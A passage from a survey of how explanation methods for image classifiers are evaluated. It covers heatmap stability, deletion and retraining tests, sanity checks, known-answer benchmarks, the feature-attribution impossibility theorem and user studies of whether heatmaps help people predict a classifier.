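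*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) used a single explanation method to measure how often models trained on tabular data make the same prediction but get different explanations. Across 24 datasets, the rank correlation between explanations was below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons. Most of the disagreement was between different families of model. In one example, a tree-based model and a linear model both rate a defendant as high-risk, but the main reason is prior convictions for the tree-based model and age for the linear one.

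Thackshanaramana attributes this to what each model family can represent. For example, if experience matters more for people with more education, a tree-based model can learn that relationship, while a linear model has to give each factor a fixed weight. More data would not remove the difference. The experiments did not include images, but convolutional networks and transformers also combine information in different ways.

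A low MeGe can therefore mean either that the explanation method is erratic or that the five networks learned different things. To find out which, one would cover the same regions for each network, as with the ears. If two networks respond identically to every such change but still get different maps, the difference comes from their internal arithmetic or the explanation software, not from what they respond to in the picture.

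How much the disagreement matters also depends on what the explanation is meant to explain. A hospital that uses one network needs an accurate map for that network, and it doesn't matter if another network would have a different map. The disagreement matters a great deal to a scientist who hopes to learn from the map how people judge authenticity, or which features distinguish two species. Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that heatmaps from a network that predicts human judgements well are only weak evidence of how people make those judgements.

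### Concepts from other pictures and other runs

Concept explanations can change even when the network and the method stay the same, because they also depend on a probe dataset, the set of pictures used to define or find the concepts. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained the same scene classifier with two labelled probe datasets, ADE20K and Pascal, and got very different explanations.

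Explanations depend on the probe dataset partly because they can only use concepts that it has labels for. If nobody has labelled beds, an explanation of "bedroom" can only use other concepts, such as pillows and lamps. The same label can also cover different pictures. Suppose one user teaches TCAV "stripes" with photographs of animals and gets the vector (0.6, 0.8), while another uses photographs of shirts and gets (0.28, 0.96). The vectors are only about 21 degrees apart. If a zebra picture has the gradient (1, −0.5), its sensitivity to stripes is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 with the first vector and 0.28 − 0.48 = −0.2 with the second. TCAV counts only the sign, so if all the zebra pictures have similar gradients, the score could fall from 1 to 0.

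TCAV's usual safeguard, repeating the test with new random pictures, shows whether a result is stable for one set of striped pictures, but not whether another set would give the same result. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe pictures that resemble the classifier's training pictures.

Sparse autoencoders don't need labelled concepts, but their features can change from one training run to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from a language model, changing only the random seed. In one case, only 30% of about 131,000 features recurred across seeds. Autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features active depended more on the seed than those with a sparsity penalty.

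For example, suppose a husky's face produces the activations (2, 1) and a beagle's face produces (2, 0). One run of an autoencoder might learn a separate feature for each breed. Another might learn one feature for a general dog face, (1, 0), and one for the husky's markings, (0, 1). It would then describe the husky as two units of the first plus one of the second. Both runs rebuild the activations perfectly, so if the autoencoder may use two features per picture, its training does not favour either result. The first run would suggest that the classifier recognises a husky's face, and the second that it recognises a dog's face with certain markings.

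Unlike in the ears and muzzle example, the difference here can't come from the classifier, because both runs describe the same network. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) found similar instability in vision models. It builds each feature vector as a weighted average of real activations, which limits the autoencoder's possible solutions and makes its features recur much more reliably. But because the added consistency comes from this restriction, the classifier doesn't necessarily use the features that recur.

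## Do explanations show what the classifier uses?

A heatmap or concept can come out the same in every run and still have little to do with how the classifier reached its label. Faithfulness therefore has to be tested separately from consistency, and all the tests are indirect. Some change the image, some change the network, and others compare the heatmap with an answer that is known or assumed to be correct.

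### Deleting and inserting pixels

Deletion, one of the two tests that Schinagl and colleagues trained their explainer on, removes the brightest pixels of the heatmap first and tracks the class probability. Suppose we run it on two heatmaps of the same husky photograph, in steps of 25%:

| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
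| Map B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

The result is the area under the curve, with straight lines between the points. For map A this is

0.25 × (0.9/2 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0/2) = 0.29

and for map B it is 0.46. Lower is better, so map A did a better job of finding the pixels that the probability depends on. For insertion, which adds the pixels back instead, a larger area is better. Sarpong and Commey credit both curves to Petsiuk and colleagues, who developed RISE.

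The areas can be compared only between maps for the same network and picture. Suppose a picture has four equal regions, two of them containing one eye each, and the map correctly ranks those two first. A classifier that needs at least one eye gives the deletion curve 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, with an area of 0.375. One that needs both eyes gives 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, with an area of 0.125. No other order would give either classifier a lower area, so the second classifier's lower area doesn't mean its map is more faithful. The curves also depend only on the order of the pixels, so a map that gives the ears 0.9 and the snow 0.8 gets the same result as one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1.

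A more serious objection, which also applies to occlusion, is that the probability may fall only because the altered picture is unlike those the network was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with a constant value, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information needed for the label, and more than four fifths of the original drop came from the first network's unfamiliarity with such pictures.

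RemOve And Retrain (ROAR) tests a heatmap method by removing the pixels it ranks highest from every training and test picture, training new networks from scratch on the altered pictures and measuring their accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better heatmap method. By this test, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages maps made from noisy copies of a picture, did worse than a single map. Two variants, which square the maps before averaging them or take their variance, did far better than a random choice.

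Retraining tests a different network from the one the heatmap explains. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies only by the snow, and a faithful heatmap marks the snow. When the snow is removed from every picture, a new network learns to recognise the faces and may be just as accurate, so the heatmap fails the test despite being faithful. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not drop until all the redundant information has been removed, and they test several levels of removal for that reason. Testing more levels doesn't solve the problem in this example, because a heatmap that is faithful to the original classifier need not rank the face highly.

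The same problem affects the small example they use to justify retraining. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. For the worst possible ranking, they put the other twelve first. Accuracy fell quickly as those twelve were removed without retraining, but with retraining it held steady until they began removing the informative features. However, all 16 features shared a common source of noise, and a linear model can use the twelve uninformative features to subtract that noise from the other four. If one feature is signal plus noise and another is the noise alone (known as a suppressor), the best prediction is the first minus the second. The original model very probably used the twelve, in which case accuracy should have fallen when they were removed without retraining.

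Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another weakness in ROAR. Blurring a heatmap cannot add information about the network, because the blur uses only the heatmap. Yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image datasets. The shape of the removed regions probably explains this. In one test, Song and colleagues removed half the pixels from bird photographs without using any network to choose them. Retrained networks were right 71% of the time when the pixels were picked individually at random, presumably because a missing pixel usually resembles its neighbours, but only 28% of the time when the pixels formed a single random rectangle.

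ROAR gives blurred maps better results because they lead it to remove larger patches. This casts doubt on the poor results for gradient maps, which are speckled. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already reported that smoothing its own maps brought their ROAR results level with Grad-CAM's. Song and colleagues found the same bias in ROAD, a variant that blends each removed area into its surroundings. Blurring improved ROAD results in 78 of 81 comparisons.

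### Scrambling the network

A heatmap that explains a network should depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back until the whole network was random. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned no general relationship between pictures and labels, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

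The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomization test. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. The maps from both failing methods looked much the same even when every weight in the classifier was random. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines and needs no training.

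Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the pixel value gave a mixed result. A handwritten digit shows why. Let the pen stroke have pixel values of 1 and the background 0:

| | Stroke | Stroke | Background | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient, trained network | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product, trained network | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient, random network | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
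| Product, random network | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Both products mark the stroke and leave the background blank, as they would for practically any network. They differ only in their signs, which many displays drop. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible in the Integrated Gradients map. But the rank correlation between the signed maps from the original and randomized networks fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Someone looking at an unsigned map could easily mistake the shape of the bird for evidence about the network.

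Researchers still disagree about what it means when a method fails a sanity check. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) attribute failures to the test images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a trained and an untrained network may both respond to it, and an accurate method would then return similar maps for both. They built tasks in which an accurate method had to return different maps. In one, each image contained two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both objects for a network with random weights.

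So Guided Backpropagation does respond to training in some cases. But this network could always ignore the second group of objects, which included baboons, and may have stopped responding to them in its early layers. The task doesn't show that the method can separate two classes that the same network recognises. The method had failed to do this in the photograph of a cat and a dog that Selvaraju and colleagues tested.

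Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them helped to develop relevance propagation, which did poorly in their own run of the test. The first objection is about how the test compares maps. A common similarity measure depends on whether two maps get brighter and darker in the same places. Two maps of pure noise don't, so a method that returned fresh noise every time would get an almost perfect result. The gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which gives them an advantage in the test.

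The second objection is that scrambling only the top of the network leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so an accurate heatmap leaves the lake dark both before and after the scrambling. In a ResNet-34, connections that skip over layers also carry information past the scrambled part. Binder and colleagues found that the class scores after scrambling one layer were still clearly correlated with the original scores. In that case, a heatmap that changed completely would be less faithful than one that stayed partly the same.

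That argument doesn't cover the final stage of the original test, in which every layer was random and the Guided Backpropagation maps still hadn't changed. But when Binder and colleagues covered regions with blurred patches and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. So two tests of faithfulness ranked the same methods in nearly opposite orders. According to Sarpong and Commey, Tomsett and colleagues found more generally that the method ranked highest by one measure often comes last on another.

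The scrambling test is therefore more useful for flagging suspect methods than for ranking those that pass. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses it only as a complementary check on new heatmap methods and refers readers to the objections.

### Pictures with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by making pictures in which they know what the classifier has to use. FunnyBirds is a set of pictures of artificial birds, with software that can remove the birds' parts one at a time. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) describes the overall FunnyBirds score as the average of three others. Completeness measures whether the explanation captures the necessary parts. Correctness measures how well the importance the explanation gives each part matches the change in output when that part is removed. Contrastivity measures whether the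 highlighted parts change appropriately with the class.

Domeniconi and colleagues built their own dataset of circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, on crowded backgrounds from *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes share the same backgrounds, so the background does not help identify the class. The networks they tested were right about 99% of the time. The researchers treated the shape's pixels as the correct heatmap and measured the cosine similarity between it and each method's map.

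This shows that the network uses the shape, but not how much of it. A network might recognise a triangle by one corner. If that corner contains a quarter of the triangle's pixels, an accurate map that marks only the corner has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the whole triangle. A map that marks the whole triangle and an area of background three times as large also gets 0.5, although it is plainly worse.

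The most troubling result with controlled pictures comes from *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark, so it was a clue to the label. In the second, half the pictures of each animal had the watermark, so it carried no information about the label. In the third, no training picture had it. Networks from the first condition relied on the watermark. Their chance of rating a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture fell from 92% to 79% when the watermark became equally common in pictures of both animals.

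Clark and colleagues then gave every network the same test pictures, with and without the watermark, and made heatmaps with Deconvolution (a relative of Guided Backpropagation), Integrated Gradients, a Shapley-based gradient method and two versions of relevance propagation. The watermark's area was about as bright in the heatmap as the rest of the picture when the watermark was absent, and about twice as bright in all three conditions when it was present. It was brightest for networks trained without watermarks. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in brightness, depending on the method, while whether it had been a clue or irrelevant during training explained 2% or 3%.

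A second experiment changed the brightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more importance in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, whether or not brightness had been a clue in training. In a variant of the watermark experiment, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour code so that dark pixels had the high numbers. The picture was the same, but two of the methods now gave the area under the watermark less importance because of it. This is expected of methods that multiply by the pixel value, as in the pen stroke example.

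Clark and colleagues conclude that visual prominence drives these heatmaps far more than what the network has learned. The results support this when the question is whether a watermark is a useful clue. They are weaker evidence about faithfulness, because a network can respond to a feature that carries no information about the label. For example, it may use the watermark as a suppressor, to correct the pixels underneath. Networks trained without watermarks also did slightly worse on watermarked pictures, so the watermark must have affected some of their scores.

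The heatmaps were also unsigned, so they didn't show whether a pixel raised or lowered the score. If half the watermark's pixels each add 3 to the dog score and the other half each subtract 3, the map shows an average importance of 3, although the watermark as a whole doesn't change the score. Measuring how much each network's score changed when the watermark appeared would have separated these cases more directly. The experiments used only one kind of convolutional network and didn't test Grad-CAM.

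A heatmap alone is still not enough to show that a network uses a shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the source tag on horse pictures using relevance propagation, with the same settings as one of the versions Clark and colleagues tested. A network that didn't use the tag could also have produced a heatmap in which it was bright. Lapuschkin and colleagues ruled this out only by editing the pictures.

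### Outlines drawn by people

When researchers don't know which parts of a real photograph the classifier uses, they often compare the heatmap with an outline that a person has drawn around the object. The pointing game checks whether the heatmap's brightest pixel lies inside the outline. Intersection over union (IoU), which Elangovan and Ting used to compare pairs of heatmaps, here measures the overlap between the highlighted region and the outlined one. If each region covers 100 cells and they share 50, together they cover 150, so the IoU is 50/150, or 0.33.

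One of the more careful benchmarks of this kind used chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined ten conditions and devices, such as fluid around the lung, an enlarged heart and medical tubes. Three others outlined them again to measure how closely experts agree. The researchers compared these outlines with heatmaps from seven methods, including Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, relevance propagation and occlusion.

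Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods but still did worse than the second group of radiologists, by an average of 24% on IoU and 29% on the pointing game. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where it reached 76% on IoU. Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists on two of the ten conditions. It did worst on small and irregular shapes, and did better when the network was more confident.

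The network could classify well even when heatmap overlap was poor. It was excellent at detecting medical devices, for example, but the brightest point of the heatmap landed on the device only 36% of the time. Grad-CAM's grid may be too coarse to trace a thin tube, or the network may recognise patients with tubes by something else in the picture, in which case the heatmap correctly highlights another area. The researchers point out that the benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations.

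If a classifier detects a collapsed lung by the chest tube that doctors use to treat it, a faithful heatmap marks the tube and scores badly on overlap with human annotations of the lung, while an unfaithful heatmap that marks the lung scores well. Sarpong and Commey therefore warn that this overlap mixes plausibility with faithfulness. A doctor who needs to find the lesion may care mainly about overlap, but a developer looking for shortcuts needs a method that can highlight areas outside the annotations.

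### Naive maps with good scores

Grad-CAM and related methods have their own evaluation metrics, some of which are easy to game. Average Drop multiplies the photograph by its heatmap, which darkens the areas where the map has low values, and measures how much the network's confidence falls. An uninformative map with the value 1 everywhere gets a perfect score because it leaves the photograph unchanged.

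A combined score called ADCC tries to prevent this by also requiring maps to be small and stable. It takes the harmonic mean of three numbers, each between 0 and 1:

ADCC = 3 / (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − average drop))

Coherency is the correlation between the map and a new map made from the masked photograph. Complexity is the average value of the map. Domeniconi and colleagues tried a map with the value 0.5 almost everywhere, plus one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Multiplying the photograph by this map only darkens it, and a network can often still recognise the result.

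Suppose this lowers the confidence by 10%. The naive map never changes, so its coherency is 1, its complexity is 0.5 and its ADCC is 0.73. A sensible map with a coherency of 0.9, a complexity of 0.3 and an average drop of 0.3 gets an only slightly higher ADCC of 0.76. In tests on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and four networks, including a transformer, the naive map got Average Drop and ADCC results comparable to those of real methods.

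ROAD detected this problem. The version that Domeniconi and colleagues used does not require retraining the network. It removes the pixels that the map ranks as most important from one copy of the picture and the least important from another, then compares the network's confidence in the two. If nearly all pixels in a map tie, their order is meaningless, so the difference in confidence is close to zero. Domeniconi and colleagues replace Average Drop with ROAD in the formula above and call the result ARCC. On their shapes, ARCC agreed best with the known answers. On FunnyBirds, it did about as well as ROAD alone. Average Drop had the lowest correlation with the known answers throughout, although many papers still report it.

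The complaint about blur still applies to ROAD, at least when researchers use it with retraining, as Song and colleagues did. The comparison with known answers also has the same weakness as the triangle example, because it treats the whole shape as the right answer.

### Scoring contrastive maps

Deletion checks an answer to "why husky?" but not to "why husky and not malamute?", because it ignores what happens to the malamute probability. The four scores that Elisha and colleagues propose alongside their taxonomy fill this gap. All of them blacken the brightest 10% of the map, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and take the area under a curve. The curves differ:

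| Question | What the curve tracks |
|---|---|
| One class against another | gap between the two probabilities |
| One class against the rest of its group | half of: drop in the class + average rise in the others |
| A whole group | average drop over the group's classes |
| One group against another | half of: average drop in the first + average rise in the second |

For the first score, suppose a network gives a photograph probabilities of 0.7 for "husky" and 0.2 for "malamute", and the map marks the pixels that favour "malamute" over "husky". Removing those pixels should widen the gap between the two probabilities, perhaps from 0.5 to 0.7. A useless map that marks only the sky would leave the gap at 0.5, or at 0.85 if the network had started with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05. The formula doesn't subtract the starting gap, so a more confident network can get a higher score even when the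 explanation is useless. Comparing methods on the same network and pictures is safer.

Elisha and colleagues tested ten combinations of method and network type. Iterated Integrated Attributions did best on all four scores. It extends Integrated Gradients over several layers, and three of the paper's four authors had helped to develop it. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, it scored 25.07 for one class against another, compared with 22.64 for Grad-CAM and 13.48 for Integrated Gradients. The trends were the same when they used blur or noise instead of black.

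Standard attention rollout ignores the class, so it can't show why a model chose one class rather than another. Yet its contrastive score on the base vision transformer was 14.66, ahead of 12.49 for a version of Grad-CAM. Elisha and colleagues adapted some methods to the new questions, so they may have changed rollout too. If they didn't, a map that is the same for every class can still do fairly well on the contrastive score.

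They also conclude from the higher scores for groups that groups are easier to explain than single classes, but the published formulas don't support that comparison. Each group has at least five classes, whose probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so the average drop over a group cannot exceed 0.2. The reported values for whole groups reach 46.57, so the experiments must have used a different scale. Readers can use the numbers to rank methods within one score, but the numbers are hard to compare across scores.

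### What the impossibility theorem rules out

All these tests look for a method that happens to work. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether some popular methods can be relied on at all. Their theorem covers methods with two properties, which both Integrated Gradients and the Shapley-based method SHAP have:

- *Completeness*, as described earlier for Integrated Gradients, except that the reference may also be an average over many inputs.
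- *Linearity*. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score is the one it would get from its own function alone.

Suppose someone wants to know whether a little more snow would raise the husky score. Let x be the amount of snow, with x = 2 in the photograph and x = 0 in the reference, and compare two classifiers that respond only to snow. The first classifier's score is x/2, which rises steadily from 0 to 1. The second's rises from 0 to 2 at x = 1, then falls to 1 at x = 2. Completeness gives snow an attribution of 1 − 0 = 1 in both cases. But more snow would raise the first classifier's score and lower the second's, so the attribution doesn't show whether more snow would raise the score.

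Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any two ways the classifier might behave near the photograph, and any attribution score, there are classifiers that behave in each way and get that same score. Linearity is what extends the argument from one feature to many. The theorem then says that, for any rule that decides between the two behaviours from the attribution alone,

share of correct "yes" answers + share of correct "no" answers ≤ 1

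where each share is for the least favourable classifier. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "yes" gives 1 + 0, so no rule is guaranteed to beat guessing.

The proof assumes that the reference lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood, as a black image usually does, and that the possible classifiers include enough functions made of straight pieces, like the second one above. Ordinary neural networks satisfy the second condition. Linear classifiers don't, and their attributions are reliable. The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because it isn't complete. The gradient gives the right answer for small enough changes but can fail for larger ones.

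Explanation methods that can't be guaranteed to work for every possible classifier might still work for the ones that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks, ten for each of eight datasets. On the three image datasets, Integrated Gradients, SHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all performed close to guessing. On tabular data, the last three sometimes did much better. However, the image experiments tested whether the methods could predict the effect of changing a single pixel, and few people use a heatmap for that. The results don't show that the same methods would fail to identify whether the label depends on the dog's face.

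*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related theorem for much simpler functions, which have only one group of correlated features. A separate score for each feature cannot represent these functions, but scores for groups of features can. The one-eye and two-eye classifiers, which have identical Shapley scores, are a familiar example.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting with a specific question and running the classifier on altered inputs until the answer is clear. Suppose the output can never change by more than the input does, and we want to know whether changing one pixel by up to 5% can move the output by at least 1%. If such an effect exists, each random trial has at least a 40% chance of revealing it, so five trials have at least a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵). For ten pixels that can all change together, the same approach needs about 20,000 trials. The number of trials grows exponentially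 with the number of pixels, so the approach is much better for testing a specific suspicion about a small feature than for searching openly for reasons.

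## Do explanations help people predict a classifier?

People can learn nothing from an explanation even if it is faithful, as with a printout of a classifier's 86 million weights. Forward simulation tests whether they learn anything. Participants study pictures with the labels that a classifier gave them, then predict its labels for new pictures. If participants who also saw explanations predict better than those who didn't, they learned something about the classifier from the explanations. The correct answer is the classifier's label, even when it is wrong, so a participant who answers "husky" for a picture of a husky gets no credit if the classifier labelled it "wolf".

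### Why the test hides the explanation

Explanations shown during a test of how well people predict a classifier can give away its answers. If the "explanation" were a green frame around every picture the classifier labels "husky" and a red one around every "wolf", anyone who saw the frames would get every answer right without learning what the classifier relies on. A heatmap could leak the label less obviously, for instance if its bright spots were usually compact for one class and scattered for the other. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) therefore showed people explanations while they were learning and removed them for the test.

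A heatmap of a new photograph is also impractical for helping people predict the classifier's label, because software must run the classifier to make the heatmap, and the label is then already available. Class-level explanations can be made without the test picture, so people could consult them throughout the test.

Hiding the explanation makes the task harder because people have to work out a rule from a few explained pictures and apply it to pictures shown without one. A poor result can mean either that the explanations were uninformative or that people saw too few of them.

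### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short paid tasks, and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed a practice round, a quiz on the instructions and an attention check. Each person did one of three tasks, and each task had eight groups of about 30 people. Six groups saw heatmaps, each from a different method, and one saw no explanations. The last group saw an uninformative map, which marks whatever tends to catch the eye in a photograph, regardless of the classifier. This was a control in case people simply concentrate harder when they have something extra to look at.

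People studied five pictures with the classifier's labels, then predicted the labels of seven new pictures. They did this three times, and during each test they could look back at the examples they had just studied. The result is a ratio:

Utility = average accuracy with explanations / average accuracy without them

In the husky task, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps were right 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the time in the three tests, an average of 82.5%. Without explanations the average was 61.6%, so Grad-CAM's Utility was 82.5/61.6 = 1.34.

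The three tasks represent different reasons for wanting an explanation:

- *Finding a bias.* The classifier had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Colin and colleagues took this task from a 2016 experiment in which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin asked people whether they trusted such a classifier, before and after seeing explanations.
- *Learning an unfamiliar skill.* The classifier told apart leaves from two plant families that people can't distinguish by outline. The clues are in the veins and the leaf margin.
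- *Understanding mistakes.* A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half of the pictures showed a mistake.

In the husky task, half of the classifier's labels were also wrong, so someone who ignored the classifier and named every animal correctly would score 50% in both animal tasks.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
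| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times pixel value | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

In the husky task, people predicted the classifier significantly more accurately with Grad-CAM, occlusion or SmoothGrad than with no explanation. In the leaf task, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients significantly improved accuracy. No method helped in the fox task. Which group people were in accounted for about 9% of the variation in accuracy in the husky task and 4% in the leaf task.

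Colin and colleagues conclude from the uninformative map that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence is weak, because the map's Utility was slightly above 1 for the leaves, and gaps of 5% or 6% between groups of 30 people can easily arise by chance. But this control makes it unlikely that extra attention produced the gains from real maps.

The ratio also makes the leaf result look weaker than it was. People who saw no explanations were already right about 75% of the time with the leaves, so the highest possible Utility was 1.33, compared with 1.62 for the huskies. People who saw Grad-CAM explanations made 54% fewer errors about the huskies and 30% fewer about the leaves than people who saw none.

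### Why the tasks came out differently

The plain gradient ranked near the bottom for the huskies and joint top for the leaves, probably partly because the features differ in size. Snow fills a large part of a photograph, and a coarse Grad-CAM map shows it as one region, whereas a plain gradient breaks it up into speckle. The veins of a leaf are thin, so a fine-grained map like the plain gradient's suits them better.

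How coarse or fine the maps were doesn't explain the result for the foxes, where neither kind helped. Colin and colleagues suggest that people needed to know which features the classifier used, while a heatmap only shows where the evidence is. If the map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the viewer still doesn't know whether the ears counted because they were long, pointed or dark. To test this, Colin and colleagues used a standard measure of visual similarity to compare the patches each method highlighted in the two classes. Utility tended to be lower when the patches looked more alike, and the fox patches looked alike with every method.

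They propose that maps may stop helping above a certain level of similarity, but one of the leaf results doesn't fit. The patches that Integrated Gradients highlighted on the leaves had a similarity of 0.411, slightly higher than any method's value for the foxes, yet those maps helped people. With only three tasks, anything else that was special about the foxes would produce the same correlation. For example, a classifier that relies on snow follows one rule, which people can pick up from a few pictures. The fox mistakes may have had a different cause in each picture. If so, no explanation of 15 pictures would prepare anyone for the 21 in the tests.

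Colin and colleagues also found that automatic faithfulness scores were a poor guide to which maps would help.

### Noticing ears, missing errors

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested a more ordinary classifier, a VGG16 network that recognised 20 kinds of object and had no deliberate bias. They asked 64 people with a technical background whether it would find a cat in each of seven pictures and a horse in each of seven others. Each question came with 12 similar pictures that the network had already classified. It had correctly found the animal in six, missed it in three and reported it in three where there was none. Half of the participants also saw relevance-propagation heatmaps of these 12 examples, but nobody saw a heatmap of the picture they were asked about. Half of all participants saw the network's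 scores for the examples, which made no significant difference.

People were right 60.7% of the time with heatmaps and 55.1% without. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.045) and equals about half a standard deviation, or less than one extra correct answer per person. Alqaraawi and colleagues call this very limited help. Colin and colleagues judge a similar effect more favourably. The ratio of accuracy with heatmaps to accuracy without them is 1.10, the same as Grad-CAM's Utility for the leaves, which Colin and colleagues count among the tasks where explanations were useful.

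The mix of pictures makes even this gain hard to interpret. Of the 14 pictures, the network found the animal in six, missed it in four and reported one that wasn't there in four. Someone who always answered "yes, the network will report the animal" would have been right on 10 of the 14, or 71%, which is higher than either group's average. The participants didn't know the mix, but a group that said "yes" more often would have scored higher without understanding the network any better.

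People expected the network to be correct for 67% of the pictures, but it was correct for only 43%. They correctly predicted 79% of its successes but only 47% of its false alarms and 37% of its misses. Heatmaps are of little use for misses, because a map for a cat that the network overlooked usually highlights very little and can't show what evidence the network would have needed.

The heatmaps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. When asked which features the network was sensitive to, people who had seen heatmaps mostly named things a heatmap can mark, such as legs, ears and outlines. These made up 84% of the features they named, compared with 55% for people without heatmaps, who more often mentioned the background, colour or image quality. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that the maps may have drawn attention away from properties of the whole image, such as contrast, which a heatmap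 can't highlight. Someone who correctly learns that ears matter also still has to guess whether a blurred, half-hidden ear is enough for the network to recognise the animal.

### Guessing the wrong label

Maps can also make people worse at predicting. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) showed 150 online workers pictures that an accurate ImageNet classifier had mislabelled. The workers saw the correct label and had to pick the classifier's wrong label from five options. The other four options were random ImageNet classes, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Some workers also saw five heatmaps of the picture: one from Grad-CAM, one from SmoothGrad and three masks that kept the most important 20%, 40% or 50% of the image.

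In one experiment, workers were right 73% of the time with the heatmaps and 81% without, but the two conditions used different pictures and most workers took part in both. A stricter repeat used the same 200 pictures in both conditions and different workers in each, 42 with heatmaps and 63 without. Workers were right 63% of the time with heatmaps and 73% without (p < 0.01).

The heatmaps were visible while people answered, which ought to have made the task easier. The damage was concentrated in two kinds of mistake:

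| Cause of the mistake, as judged by Shen and Huang | With heatmaps | Without |
|---|---|---|
| The object looks like another class | 66% | 84% |
| The setting suggests another class | 41% | 59% |
| The classifier used only part of the object | 57% | 52% |
| The classifier chose another object in the picture | 74% | 71% |

The small gains in the last two rows were not significant. Common sense probably works well for the first two kinds. If a picture shows something that looks like a carousel, and "carousel" is on a list with four random classes, a heatmap can add little. Seeing five heatmaps that point to different places could easily make someone doubt the obvious answer. Because each worker saw all five, we can't tell whether one good map would have done less harm. The random options also made the task unlike the fox task, where the two possible answers looked alike.

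### A graph of tested patches

Shitole and colleagues found a far larger effect with their structured attention graph, which shows how the classifier's confidence drops as patches of an image are hidden. They randomly assigned 60 engineering students to see the graph, Grad-CAM maps or maps from I-GOS, a method that searches for a mask using Integrated Gradients. Each of ten questions showed two copies of a photograph with different parts hidden. Students had to predict which copy would get the higher score for the original label, first without the explanation and then with it on the screen.

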